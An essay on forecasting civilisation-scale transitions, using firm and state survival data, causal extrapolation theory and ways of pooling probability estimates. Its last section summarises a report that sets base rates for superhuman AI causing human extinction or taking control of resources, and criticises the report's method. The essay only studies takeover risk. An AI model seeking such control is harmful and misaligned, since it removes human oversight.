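Yudkowsky's main reply was that more than one theory can fit the nearby cases. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. He takes the doubling time to be 18 months, which could mean 18 months on the calendar or 18 months of thinking by researchers. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the record fits both theories equally well.

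The theories would come apart if the researchers were themselves software running on the latest chips. By the calendar theory, each doubling would still take 18 months. By the other, each doubling would double the researchers' speed and so halve the wait for the next one:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

Computing power would then become infinite within three years, much as output does in Roodman's model. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. He thought it more sensible to tie progress to the amount of thinking done than to calendar time, but he based this on general knowledge about causes, since the record of chip progress could not be used to tell which was right.

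Data can fit a model while testing only a small part of it. In one theory of growth, people produce new ideas by combining old ones three at a time, so 100 ideas would give 161,700 combinations. The theory's conclusions depend only on there being more ideas than people to exploit them. Economic data that fit the theory therefore support that assumption, but not the account of where ideas come from.

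A theory that fits the past can still go wrong when someone applies it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky noted that by 2008 supercomputers were more powerful than Moravec had predicted, but the artificial intelligence Moravec expected to come with them had not arrived.

Hanson replied that he was relying on growth theory, which hundreds of researchers had tested for decades, while Yudkowsky was asking people to believe his own new ideas. Yudkowsky asked how many assumptions someone can add to an old model before it counts as a new one. Hanson had adapted a standard model to an economy with machine workers, and Yudkowsky complained that it ignored how fast those workers might think. Hanson answered that the model's single measure of labour already included speed.

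Neither of them settled where a tested theory ends and an untested one begins. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson suggests some practical checks, such as comparing what related ideas imply about the same examples. A forecaster with two rival theories learns most from small cases in which the theories disagree, even if such cases are rare, because the cases in which they agree won't help her choose.

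### What can carry over

Scale transfer means using evidence about a mechanism in small systems to judge the same mechanism in a large one. Several things might carry over, some more reliably than others.

| What might carry over | Example from a firm | Main risk at world scale |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Reinvested gains lead to further gains | The world lacks something the firm relied on |
| Direction | More reinvestment means faster growth | Side effects outweigh the benefit |
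| Functional form | Growth is exponential | The curve bends beyond the sizes studied |
| Rate | Output doubles every five years | Almost any difference changes it |
| Threshold | Growth takes off once 50 people work on improvements | Nobody knows how to scale up the 50 |

Existence and direction travel better than rates and thresholds because they survive more kinds of difference. An equation in Khosrowi (2019), *Extrapolation of causal effects*, helps to show why. When a cause *X* rises by one unit, the outcome changes by

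*b* + *gW*,

where *W* is some other condition, *b* is the effect of *X* alone and *g* measures how much *W* alters that effect. If *b* is 2, *g* is 1 and *W* is 3 in the firms studied, the effect is 5. If *W* is only 1 in the larger system, the effect falls to 3 but keeps its direction. Reversing the direction takes a bigger change, such as *g* becoming −1 while *W* stays at 3, which gives an effect of −1. This can happen. In an example of Khosrowi's, extra lessons make schooling more effective in one place and less effective in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need them.

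The philosopher Nancy Cartwright reaches a similar conclusion in *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*. A cause generally has the same average effect in two populations only if they share the same causal laws and the same mix of people. The effect will still have the same direction if the mix differs, provided the laws are the same and the cause pushes every group the same way.

A forecast with a date depends heavily on the rate of growth. If an investor earns 5 per cent interest and reinvests 80 per cent of it, her wealth doubles about every 17 years. If she reinvests only 0.1 per cent of the interest, doubling takes about 14,000 years. The mechanism, direction and exponential form are the same in both cases, but she would notice the growth in her lifetime only in the first. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better chips. He guessed that giving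 them computers from ten years in the future would shorten the 18-month doubling time by only about a month.

Thresholds are also hard to scale up. If growth takes off in firms of 1,000 people once 50 of them work on improvements, the threshold might be 50 people or 5 per cent of the total, which for the world is more than 400 million people. Data from firms of one size can't distinguish the two, though data from firms of many sizes might.

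### What else a cause needs

A cause usually needs supporting factors to produce its effect. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) discusses a book in which Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie set out what a planner must show before concluding that a policy will work for some people in a new place. The policy must have worked in the original place, the same causal principle must hold in the new place once the policy is in force, and the supporting factors must be present for at least some people there. A forecaster of transitions needs to show more, because the supporting factors have to be present for most of humanity.

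*Warranting the use of causal claims* gives two reasons why predictions of this kind fail. The helping factors a cause needs tend to be particular to the place studied, and researchers often describe the cause too concretely for it to apply elsewhere. "Handing out bed nets" may reduce malaria in one district and do nothing in another where people use the nets for fishing. "Keeping mosquitoes off people while they sleep" is a better description of what worked. But more rival theories can fit the same cases when the description is more abstract, so forecasters can't solve the problem just by describing causes in general terms.

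Expanding a programme can remove the supporting factors it depends on. Cartwright describes trials in Tennessee in which smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut class sizes almost in half across the state within a year, and scores hardly improved. It suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and could find them only by accepting much lower quality. On the usual account, small classes still helped, but worse teaching and rooms cancelled the benefit.

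Cartwright calls this kind of steady contribution a stable tendency. The earth pulls on a pin even while a magnet lifts it, and small classes can help pupils even when something else keeps their scores from rising. If a mechanism has a stable tendency, we can say which way it pushes in a new setting without knowing everything else that affects the outcome there. However, she warns that a successful trial is not enough to establish a stable tendency, and that many causes work only in particular combinations. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that reasoning from tendencies suited physics and political economy, but not the study of society in general.

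### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers test suspected poisons on rats because they can't test them on people. But to know that rats are a good guide, they seem to need to know how the poison acts in people, which would make the rat tests unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. A forecaster who studies firms to learn about civilisations faces it too, because she seems to need to know how a mechanism works in a civilisation before she can tell whether evidence from firms is relevant.

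Steel's answer is to compare only the stages at which the two systems are most likely to differ. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott retells Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes cancer in rats but did not seem to in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but that could have had another cause. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed a mutation found in exposed rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

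It is most useful to compare the small and large systems at a late stage that every effect has to pass through. If the effect reaches that stage in both systems, differences at earlier stages have not blocked it. For a civilisation-scale transition, one such stage is the spread of a new method of production to most of humanity. Farming and industry both spread that far, so we have evidence about this stage at full scale. A forecaster could study how new methods begin in firms and regions, then use those two transitions to judge whether the methods would spread.

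Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps much when the event has never happened in the larger system. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. In a country where nobody has had a bed net, no statistics can show whether people would hang the nets or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for instance by exposing local mosquitoes to the nets' insecticide and asking residents what they would do with a net. Their answers may be unreliable, but researchers can collect them before anyone hands out nets. Similarly, a forecaster can check whether useful techniques now cross borders quickly, without waiting for a transition.

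A change can also alter the system that produced it. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, nearly everyone gained. But growing two crops required quick harvests, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Wages fell, and the landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses they had once used to secure workers. A forecast based on how good harvests affected wages before the project would have got the later effect wrong. Likewise, a relationship that holds when a civilisation-scale transition begins may fail before the transition is complete.

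*Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), a review of Steel's book, raises a problem much like Yudkowsky's. Different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so showing that a cause works in both systems does not show that it works the same way in each. Small tests do sometimes predict large events. In one example Russo describes, economists used laboratory experiments to test several designs for an auction of American broadcasting licences. The government used one of the designs in 1994, and the results were as expected. But the government could write the rules of the real auction to match the experiment, which nobody can do for a civilisation.

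### How a firm differs from a civilisation

Russo also notes that extrapolation can mean generalising from a sample to the population it came from, or to a different population. Using data on some firms to learn about the world economy is much harder than using it to learn about all firms, because a firm is only a part of that economy. A firm can grow tenfold by taking its rivals' customers, but the rivals' losses cancel that gain in the total for all firms.

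When a firm fails, its rivals replace it. An industry can improve because better firms displace worse ones, even if no single firm learns anything. Civilisation as a whole has no rival to replace it. The same process can operate among the firms and states within it, but a change that damages all of them at once leaves no healthy competitor to replace those that fail.

A firm relies on courts, roads, schools and markets that it did not build. These are supporting factors in Cartwright's sense, and a study of firms in one country may overlook them because every firm there has them. A firm can also buy machines and hire skilled people from outside, but the world has to produce its own, and California's shortage of teachers shows how much that can matter.

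Firms usually have short lives compared with transitions. Researchers can therefore watch many of them from start to finish, but a mechanism that takes two centuries to build up won't appear in 20 years of company records. The speed of change in firms may also exaggerate how fast the world could change. When a firm reorganises, people who dislike the change may resign, and the firm can hire others who accept it, but people who oppose a change in their civilisation remain part of it.

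Size itself may also affect how fast a mechanism works. Going from a firm of 1,000 people to a world of more than 8 billion means multiplying by ten almost seven times. Suppose a mechanism works 10 per cent more slowly with each tenfold increase in size. Between firms of 100 and 10,000 people, its rate would fall by 19 per cent, which would be hard to detect in messy data. Between a firm of 1,000 and the whole world, it would fall by about half. If the rate instead fell by 30 per cent with each tenfold increase, the world's rate would be about a twelfth of the firm's.

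Cases of intermediate size can show whether such a drift exists. The preprint *Going beyond the single case* (2022) recommends comparing both the parts of a process and the conditions around it before generalising from one case to others. A forecaster could do this for firms, then regions, then states. A state of 80 million people has about a hundredth of the world's population, so generalising from states to the world is a much smaller step than generalising directly from firms.

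### How far small cases can move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 that a proposed mechanism is real. She then studies firms and gets results that are six times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. This figure of six is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem multiplies her initial odds, 0.3 to 0.7, by six:

(0.3 / 0.7) × 6 = 2.57.

Odds of 2.57 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.72. She still needs the chance that the mechanism transfers to the whole world, say 0.5, and the chance that it then causes a transition within 100 years, say 0.2. Her estimate is

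P(real) × P(transfers | real) × P(transition | real and transfers).

Before the study, her estimate was 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 per cent. Afterwards it was 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 7.2 per cent. Even if she became certain that the mechanism was real, her estimate would be only 10 per cent.

| Evidence | Mechanism is real | Transfers if real | Transition within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
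| Likelihood ratio of 6 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of 60 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 9.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1/6 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of 6, plus good evidence of transfer | 0.72 | 0.9 | 13.0% |

Making the evidence from firms ten times stronger adds 2.4 percentage points, whereas good evidence of transfer adds 5.8. Yudkowsky's objection helps to explain the difference. Suppose the mechanism has two equally likely versions that fit firms equally well, but only one also works at world scale. Each new study of firms supports both versions equally, so the chance of transfer stays at one half.

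The fourth row needs care because the mechanism may operate only above some size that no firm reaches. Its absence in firms would then be weak evidence about the world, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, so her estimate should barely fall.

The calculation also assumes that no other cause could produce a transition. If other causes independently have a 5 per cent chance of producing one this century, her overall estimate is 7.9 per cent before the study and 11.8 per cent after it.

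If a mechanism that is real and transfers has the same 20 per cent chance of causing a transition in every century, the chance that it causes at least one in ten centuries is 89 per cent. Her estimate for this route over 1,000 years is then 32 per cent (0.36 × 0.89). A longer period would add little, because the estimate cannot exceed 36 per cent, the chance that the mechanism is real and transfers.

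## What firms, organisations, regions and states have shown

That calculation used made-up probabilities for whether a mechanism is real and whether it transfers. Researchers have measured several mechanisms that a forecaster might want to transfer. The first concerns the survival of firms and states.

### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They treated a company as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped reporting them, and asked whether a company's risk of dying changes with age. Some earlier researchers thought that young firms fail more often because they lack experience. Others thought that founding capital protects firms at first, or that old firms become too rigid to adapt.

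A company's chance of disappearing in the next year depended very little on its age. About half the companies disappeared within roughly ten years, and one that had survived for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had survived for ten. The main exception is that fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant rate implies, possibly because a newly listed company has just raised money.

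The size of the hazard is less certain. Counting only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study gives about 0.099 a year, while including the survivors gives 0.058. At the higher rate 37 per cent of companies last ten years, and at the lower rate 56 per cent do. The gap is far wider over 100 years, which 1 in 20,000 companies survive at the higher rate and 1 in 330 at the lower. Using a rate of about 0.1, Daepp and colleagues calculate that out of 100 million companies, some 4,500 would last 100 years and none would last 200. At 0.058, about 900 would last 200 years. Neither rate can account for Kongo Gumi, which reputedly began in AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. A rate measured over 60 years can therefore produce misleading forecasts over centuries, even for companies.

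A company can also disappear without failing. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 per cent of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 per cent. The world economy cannot be bought or merged with another, so a forecaster might reasonably exclude those cases, which would lower the rate considerably.

### How long states last

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied the same kind of survival analysis to premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the pattern appeared in two databases, one of 324 states and one of 291. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years and never levels off in this way, according to Washington State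 University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

Studies of empires have found no such rise. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age, using 41 empires that lasted about 220 years on average. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires. Their average lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, close to the 207 that a constant hazard would imply. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant hazard, though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. (The test was also lenient, because he took the average from the same data he was testing.)

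The table treats each hazard as constant. The second row uses the company rate multiplied by 8 per cent, the share of disappearances due to bankruptcy or liquidation.

| What ends | Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, for any reason | 0.058 | 44% | 99.7% |
| Listed companies, by bankruptcy or liquidation | 0.0046 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Empires in Arbesman | 0.0045 | 4.4% | 37% |
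| Empires in Ciliberti | 0.0034 | 3.3% | 28% |

Companies disappear 13 to 17 times as fast as empires, but under the narrower definition of an ending the difference almost vanishes. That match is probably a coincidence, since the company records list another 28 per cent of disappearances as "other", and some of those may have been failures. Because the definition can change the rate twelvefold, a rate for companies should not be applied to states, let alone to the world, without checking that "ending" means the same thing in each case.

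Whether a state's hazard, its yearly chance of ending, rises with age also matters for forecasts. If the hazard climbs steadily from zero to 0.5 per cent over a state's first 200 years and then stays there, the average lifespan is about 290 years, much the same as with a constant hazard of one in 300. But the chance of ending in the next 100 years is 28 per cent for every state under the constant hazard, while under the rising one it is 14 per cent for a ten-year-old state and 39 per cent for a 250-year-old one.

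The studies may disagree because they count different things. Ciliberti's database counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the larger of the two databases that Scheffer's team used. In that database, the end of a state can mean the collapse of its whole society, the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire, or a coup that installed a new dynasty. Kemp hopes to separate these kinds of ending in future versions.

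The records may also leave out states that failed quickly. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach*, explains that a constant hazard predicts more early collapses than the databases contain, and examines whether survivorship bias could be responsible. For example, if 1,000 states all have a constant hazard of one in 300 a year, about 283 of them end in their first century. If historians have no record of half of those, the recorded risk is 16 per cent in the first century and 28 per cent in the second, so the risk seems to rise with age even though it is constant.

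Few companies or states disappear early on, but in both cases researchers may have started counting after the most dangerous period. A company enters the database only once it has listed its shares, and historians may not recognise a state until it has been governing for some time. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found a different pattern in some countries, where the risk was high for new regimes, lower in middle age and rising later.

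None of this gives a hazard for civilisation as a whole. Kemp leaves civilisations out of his database because scholars have no accepted definition of one and so cannot agree on when one begins or ends. Industrial society's age of about 250 years is no reason to place it on the plateau of Scheffer's curve. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that serve a few at the expense of the rest as possible causes of the rising risk. These causes are more likely than the curve to apply at world scale, but the study hasn't shown which of them was responsible.

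Forecasters could at least look for slower recovery from shocks, which tends to occur in systems that are losing resilience. The Pueblo societies of the American south-west went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and *Resilience* reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Researchers could measure how quickly the world economy recovers from shocks without waiting for it to collapse.

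### Bursts and small steps

Hanson and Roodman disagreed about whether world growth rises in steps or along a smooth curve. Researchers who study organisations have a similar disagreement. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, organisations go through long periods of small adjustments and occasional short upheavals in which nearly everything changes.

Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the theory on American minicomputer makers. A large majority of the transformations happened quickly and affected most or all of the firm's activities. Small changes did not add up to a transformation.

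Later work found more variety in how organisations change. *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005) repeated the test in a less turbulent industry, using 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995. Rapid and gradual transformations were both common. *The art of continuous change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) likewise argues that many firms change continuously. The minicomputer result may therefore reflect the turbulence of that industry more than a pattern common to organisations in general.

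The banks were more likely to transform suddenly after hiring a chief executive from outside or after a substantial change in regulation. Both triggers came from outside the bank, much as the end of the ice age came from outside the economy. A severe fall in performance made a bank less likely to transform at all.

These studies are weak evidence about whether the next civilisation-scale transition will be sudden. They define transformation as a change in strategy and organisation, while Hanson defines a transition by a jump in the growth rate. Sudden transformation had no significant effect on the banks' later performance, so an organisation can change almost everything about itself without growing faster.

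Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the period one compares it with. The 250 years since industrialisation began are about 2 per cent of the time since farming began, equivalent to one year in the history of a 50-year-old firm. On that scale industrialisation was sudden, although nobody who lived through it saw more than part of it.

If transitions build up gradually, a forecaster learns more from how far the present change has gone than from a hazard rate. The bank study is a reason to allow for both gradual and sudden transitions, but the proportion of each may differ for civilisations.

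### Forty-one counties

Crafts complained that historians had many possible causes to test but only one first industrial revolution to test them on. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, partly avoid this problem by comparing the 41 counties of England. They ask why the low-wage north industrialised while the richer south lost much of its existing manufacturing.

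The study's outcome is the share of men in each county who worked in textiles in 1831. To estimate how many skilled workers a county had before the mills grew, the study uses mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s, under masters who had trained a generation earlier.

Skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment. By the paper's estimates, a county with 10 per cent more skilled workers than another would have a textile share about 21 per cent higher, and one with 10 per cent higher wages would have a share about 44 per cent lower. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal explain almost none of the variation.

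To check whether existing mills had attracted skilled workers, Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, which they expected to be low where metalworkers were already plentiful. Their results stayed the same. They also looked at trades whose technology was not changing, such as shoemaking and food processing. Skills and low wages explained little in those trades, which suggests that the textile result reflects mechanisation rather than manufacturing in general.

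This is much better evidence about causes than a comparison of England with France, but it answers a narrower question. A simplified version of the model is

textile share in a county = *a* + *b* × skills + *c* × wages + error.

The constant *a* includes everything the counties had in common. Kelly and colleagues mention several examples, including weak guilds, a navy that bought precision metal goods and a growing belief that technical knowledge could improve life. Comparing counties can't show how much any of these mattered, because every county had them. Perhaps no county would have industrialised without them.

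The county data are also almost no help in estimating how likely industrialisation was in the first place. Suppose one historian thinks that in 1700 it was almost certain to happen in England within 150 years, and another thinks it was a fluke. Both can expect that, once it happened, mills would appear where mechanics were plentiful and wages low, so the county pattern has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between their views. The pattern does help predict where a new method will take hold once somebody has invented it.

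The mechanism is harder to apply to other countries. Allen argued that high wages encouraged mechanisation in Britain. Within England, areas with higher wages mechanised less, but this doesn't refute Allen, because he compares countries. However, Kelly and colleagues add that highly skilled workers were cheaper in England than in France, and that English artisans kept moving to France for work. They also describe two French inventors who built important types of lathe before English toolmakers did. Nobody in France developed either machine further, so France may have been shorter of skilled mechanics than of inventors.

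One also cannot simply add up the county figures, because part of the north's growth came at the expense of the south. If every county had gained 10 per cent more mechanics, the national textile industry would probably have grown by less than those figures imply. Wages rose sharply in the north and collapsed in the south, so the national average made living standards look almost unchanged. A forecaster who watched only world averages could similarly miss the early decades of a transition.

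Kelly and colleagues reject the slogan that low wages and mechanical skill caused the Industrial Revolution. They see the Industrial Revolution as the result of a contingent process that went back centuries. This is a reason not to read the 70 per cent as a measure of how predictable industrialisation was.

### Owners who hand over control

A transition could also change who makes the important decisions, if most people left them to institutions they could not supervise. Companies have a similar arrangement on a small scale, because shareholders own the firm but managers run it.

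*Shareholder Empowerment and Ownership Structure in a Free-Contracting Environment* (Burkart, Miglietta and Ostergaard, 2026) studies 85 listed industrial firms in Norway at the turn of the twentieth century. Norway then had no company law setting out who should decide what, so each firm wrote its own rules. Some parts of the country had few wealthy investors, which forced firms there to sell shares to people of modest means. The study could therefore treat the mix of owners as partly an accident of geography.

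Firms with mostly small shareholders handed more decisions to managers. The proposed reason is that small owners have little incentive to inform themselves. Suppose information that costs 500 kroner would make a decision worth 100,000 kroner more to the firm. An owner with a tenth of the shares would gain 10,000 kroner from buying it, but an owner with a thousandth would gain only 100 and so would not buy it, even though the owners as a group would gain far more than it costs.

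The details fit this explanation. Small shareholders were more likely to delegate decisions about borrowing, issuing shares and buying or selling assets, where managers knew more than they did. They were no more likely to delegate decisions about dividends, which tend to divide owners. Where shareholders kept more decisions for themselves, the rules also tended to give them more time to inspect the books before meetings. Boards of directors existed to settle disputes among owners, but the results were nearly identical in firms without one, so such disputes probably don't explain the results.

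This effect could well run in the same direction in larger groups, since a citizen of a large country has even less reason to study a decision than a small shareholder does. But the Norwegian evidence is about owners delegating decisions and doesn't show them losing control against their will. In these firms the shareholders' general meeting remained the most powerful body and kept the largest number of decisions. Burkart and colleagues studied the written rules, so their results can't show how often managers got their way in practice or whether owners ever failed to take a power back. Unlike humanity, shareholders who disliked the outcome could also leave, by selling their shares.

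### Cultural drift

Hanson has proposed a mechanism that depends on the difference between many small systems and one large one. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, explains it. Evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. In the past couple of centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few large ones. War and famine have also become less common, so cultures that work badly are less likely to die out. Cultures still change, but selection no longer weeds out the harmful changes, so cultures drift.

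Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates, which he interprets as a sign that the dominant world culture is becoming less able to sustain itself. He expects several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation, while groups such as the Amish and Mennonites keep growing and eventually predominate. He doesn't think humanity would die out, but the way most people live would change profoundly enough to count as a civilisation-scale transition.

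Companies are the natural comparison because there are many of them and they compete. In the bank study, banks whose performance fell sharply became less likely to transform, which gives some support to the claim that organisations correct themselves poorly. If troubled firms rarely reform, an industry has to improve mainly by replacing them.

Daepp and colleagues found that older companies don't disappear faster than younger ones, as they should if company cultures decayed over time. Decay could still be happening if the weakest companies disappear early, because the sturdiness of the survivors could offset it. It is also unclear how strongly selection acts on companies, because nearly half of disappearances are mergers, and buyers often want a healthy company. The states in Scheffer's study fit the idea of decay better, at least for their first two centuries.

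A simple model shows how much the strength of selection matters. In it, each culture has a score for how well it works. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, and random changes lower every score by one point per generation. Each generation, the worst cultures fail and copies of the survivors replace them, while new variation keeps the spread the same.

| Share of cultures that fail per generation | Gain from selection | Loss from drift | Net change in average score |
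|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.95 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 4.5% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 1 | −0.73 |
| None, or only one culture exists | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same mechanism produces improvement in the first row and decline in the last two, so even the direction of the effect may not carry over from companies to the world. The result also depends on changes being harmful on average. If people usually change their culture for the better, one culture could improve indefinitely without competitors. Applying the model requires an estimate of how harmful typical changes are, and nobody has a good way to measure that for a world culture.

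She would also have to decide how many cultures there are. People in Tokyo and Toronto may have much in common in work, schooling and family size while differing in religion, law and language. She might find one dominant culture if she counted by attitudes to children, but she would find many if she counted by religion. Hanson's own example is that the Amish might one day replace the present majority. This suggests that selection between cultures hasn't stopped, because it implies that cultures still differ and that one is growing faster than the rest.

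The forum post makes a related objection. When a better-adapted culture replaces a less well-adapted one, selection is working as it should, so from whose point of view is this a problem? Hanson replied that people value parts of their culture that would be lost, as Romans might have regretted Christian culture replacing theirs. He added that the fall of a culture as global as ours would probably do widespread damage. For a forecaster, the probability of the change doesn't depend on whether it would be bad.

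"Adaptive" is harder to define before the outcome is known. If it means "survives", any culture that disappears was badly adapted by definition, and the theory can't be wrong. Birth rates are an independent but incomplete measure, because cultures also gain members through migration and conversion and lose them when children leave. One commenter on the post expects that a growing Amish population would change, with liberal groups splitting off until they formed a majority much like today's. Others doubt that a smaller population would innovate less. Hanson answers that the best models and data indicate it would, and Jones's model of ideas also predicts this.

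According to Hanson, the Amish and Mennonites double in number every 20 years. A group of half a million growing at that rate would have 16 million members after 100 years, 512 million after 200 and more than 8 billion after 280. Even on his assumptions, then, fully replacing today's majority culture would take more than 100 years but could happen within 1,000. The population decline he expects could be well under way within 100 years.

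## Combining estimates, and when to give a range

Two transitions in 300,000 years give a rate of 0.07 per cent a century. One transition since farming began gives 0.8 per cent, and counting farming itself raises that to about 2 per cent. A forecaster who gives some weight to a growth model might add a fourth figure, say 30 per cent. She can average the four, report them as a range or decline to give a number.

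### Two kinds of average

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 0.07, 0.8, 2 and 30 per cent is 8.2 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, is much lower:

(0.0007 × 0.008 × 0.02 × 0.3)^(1/4) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 per cent.

The same calculation puts the chance of no transition at 90.8 per cent, so the two results add up to only 92. Rescaling them to add up to 100 raises the chance of a transition to 1.5 per cent. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the same answer.)

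| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, 0.8% and 2% | 0.96% | 0.48% |
| The same three and 30% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| The same three and 60% | 15.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.0007%, 0.8%, 2% and 30% | 8.2% | 0.43% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate and barely changes with the lowest. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes in either, but a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

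The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean when one model is roughly right and nobody knows which. If each of the four estimates has a one in four chance of coming from the right model, the probability of a transition is their average.

The geometric mean suits estimates from people who started with the same beliefs and then saw different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people with the same initial beliefs about a coin that is tossed twice. One sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails, so between them they know the whole sequence. Geometric averaging of their probabilities for the four possible sequences gives heads-then-tails a probability of 1, because at least one of them has ruled out each of the other sequences. Arithmetic averaging gives it a probability of one third.

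Geometric averaging works less well if they average their beliefs about the coin's bias. Suppose one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging gives them the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 heads in 200. The combined estimate is centred in the right place, but it reflects only half as much evidence as they have.

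With more than two outcomes, averaging log odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. In an example from the essay, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.5 per cent. A commenter suggested rescaling the results to total 100 per cent, but the essayist replied that the estimate for one event would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

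Sometimes no average is right. If two experts both start at 50 per cent, then each find independent evidence and move down to 25, someone who trusts them should go down to 10. If they both started at 10 per cent and moved up to 25, that person should go up to 50.

Nearly all estimates of the next transition use farming and industry, so they hardly ever rest on independent evidence. They differ because their assumptions about the hazard conflict, and at most one of those assumptions can be right. That favours the arithmetic mean, but not equal weights. With equal weights, the hypothetical 30 per cent estimate contributes 7.5 of the average's 8.2 percentage points. Reducing its weight from 25 to 5 per cent, and sharing the rest equally, would lower the average to 2.4 per cent. Equal weights also give an approach more influence when more variants of it are listed. Adding four more ways of counting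 by years, each giving 1 per cent, would lower the average from 8.2 to 4.6 per cent without adding any evidence.

Several commenters on the essay preferred to settle the matter by testing, and reported that averaging log odds beats averaging probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting website. But Metaculus questions attract many forecasters who each know something about the answer, which is unlike having four rival models of the same two events.

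### Base rates from several imperfect classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines many loosely similar reference classes into starting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and of the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. The table gives its main figures on extinction and serious failure, mostly over 50 years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
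|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction per invention | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing everyone | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |

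The arithmetic means in the first two rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. His estimate of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on how he combines the classes, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. The averages for control of resources range from 16 to 26 per cent.

Every stage requires judgement. Freitas-Groff chose the classes and their members, and gave less weight to those that seemed less relevant to him. He replaced estimates of zero with the next lowest value, because a single zero would make a geometric mean zero. No invention has caused human extinction, so his third row depends heavily on the prior. With the prior he used, after *n* inventions that have not caused extinction, the next has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of doing so. Counting seven broad kinds of invention would give 6.3 per cent, and counting 81 separate inventions would give 0.6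 per cent, which are close to the ends of his range.

In the fourth row, the geometric mean is nearly twice the arithmetic mean and higher than any estimate Freitas-Groff lists for that class. A geometric mean can never exceed an arithmetic mean with the same weights, so there is probably a mistake in the weights or the calculations. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and does not recommend it as the final word.

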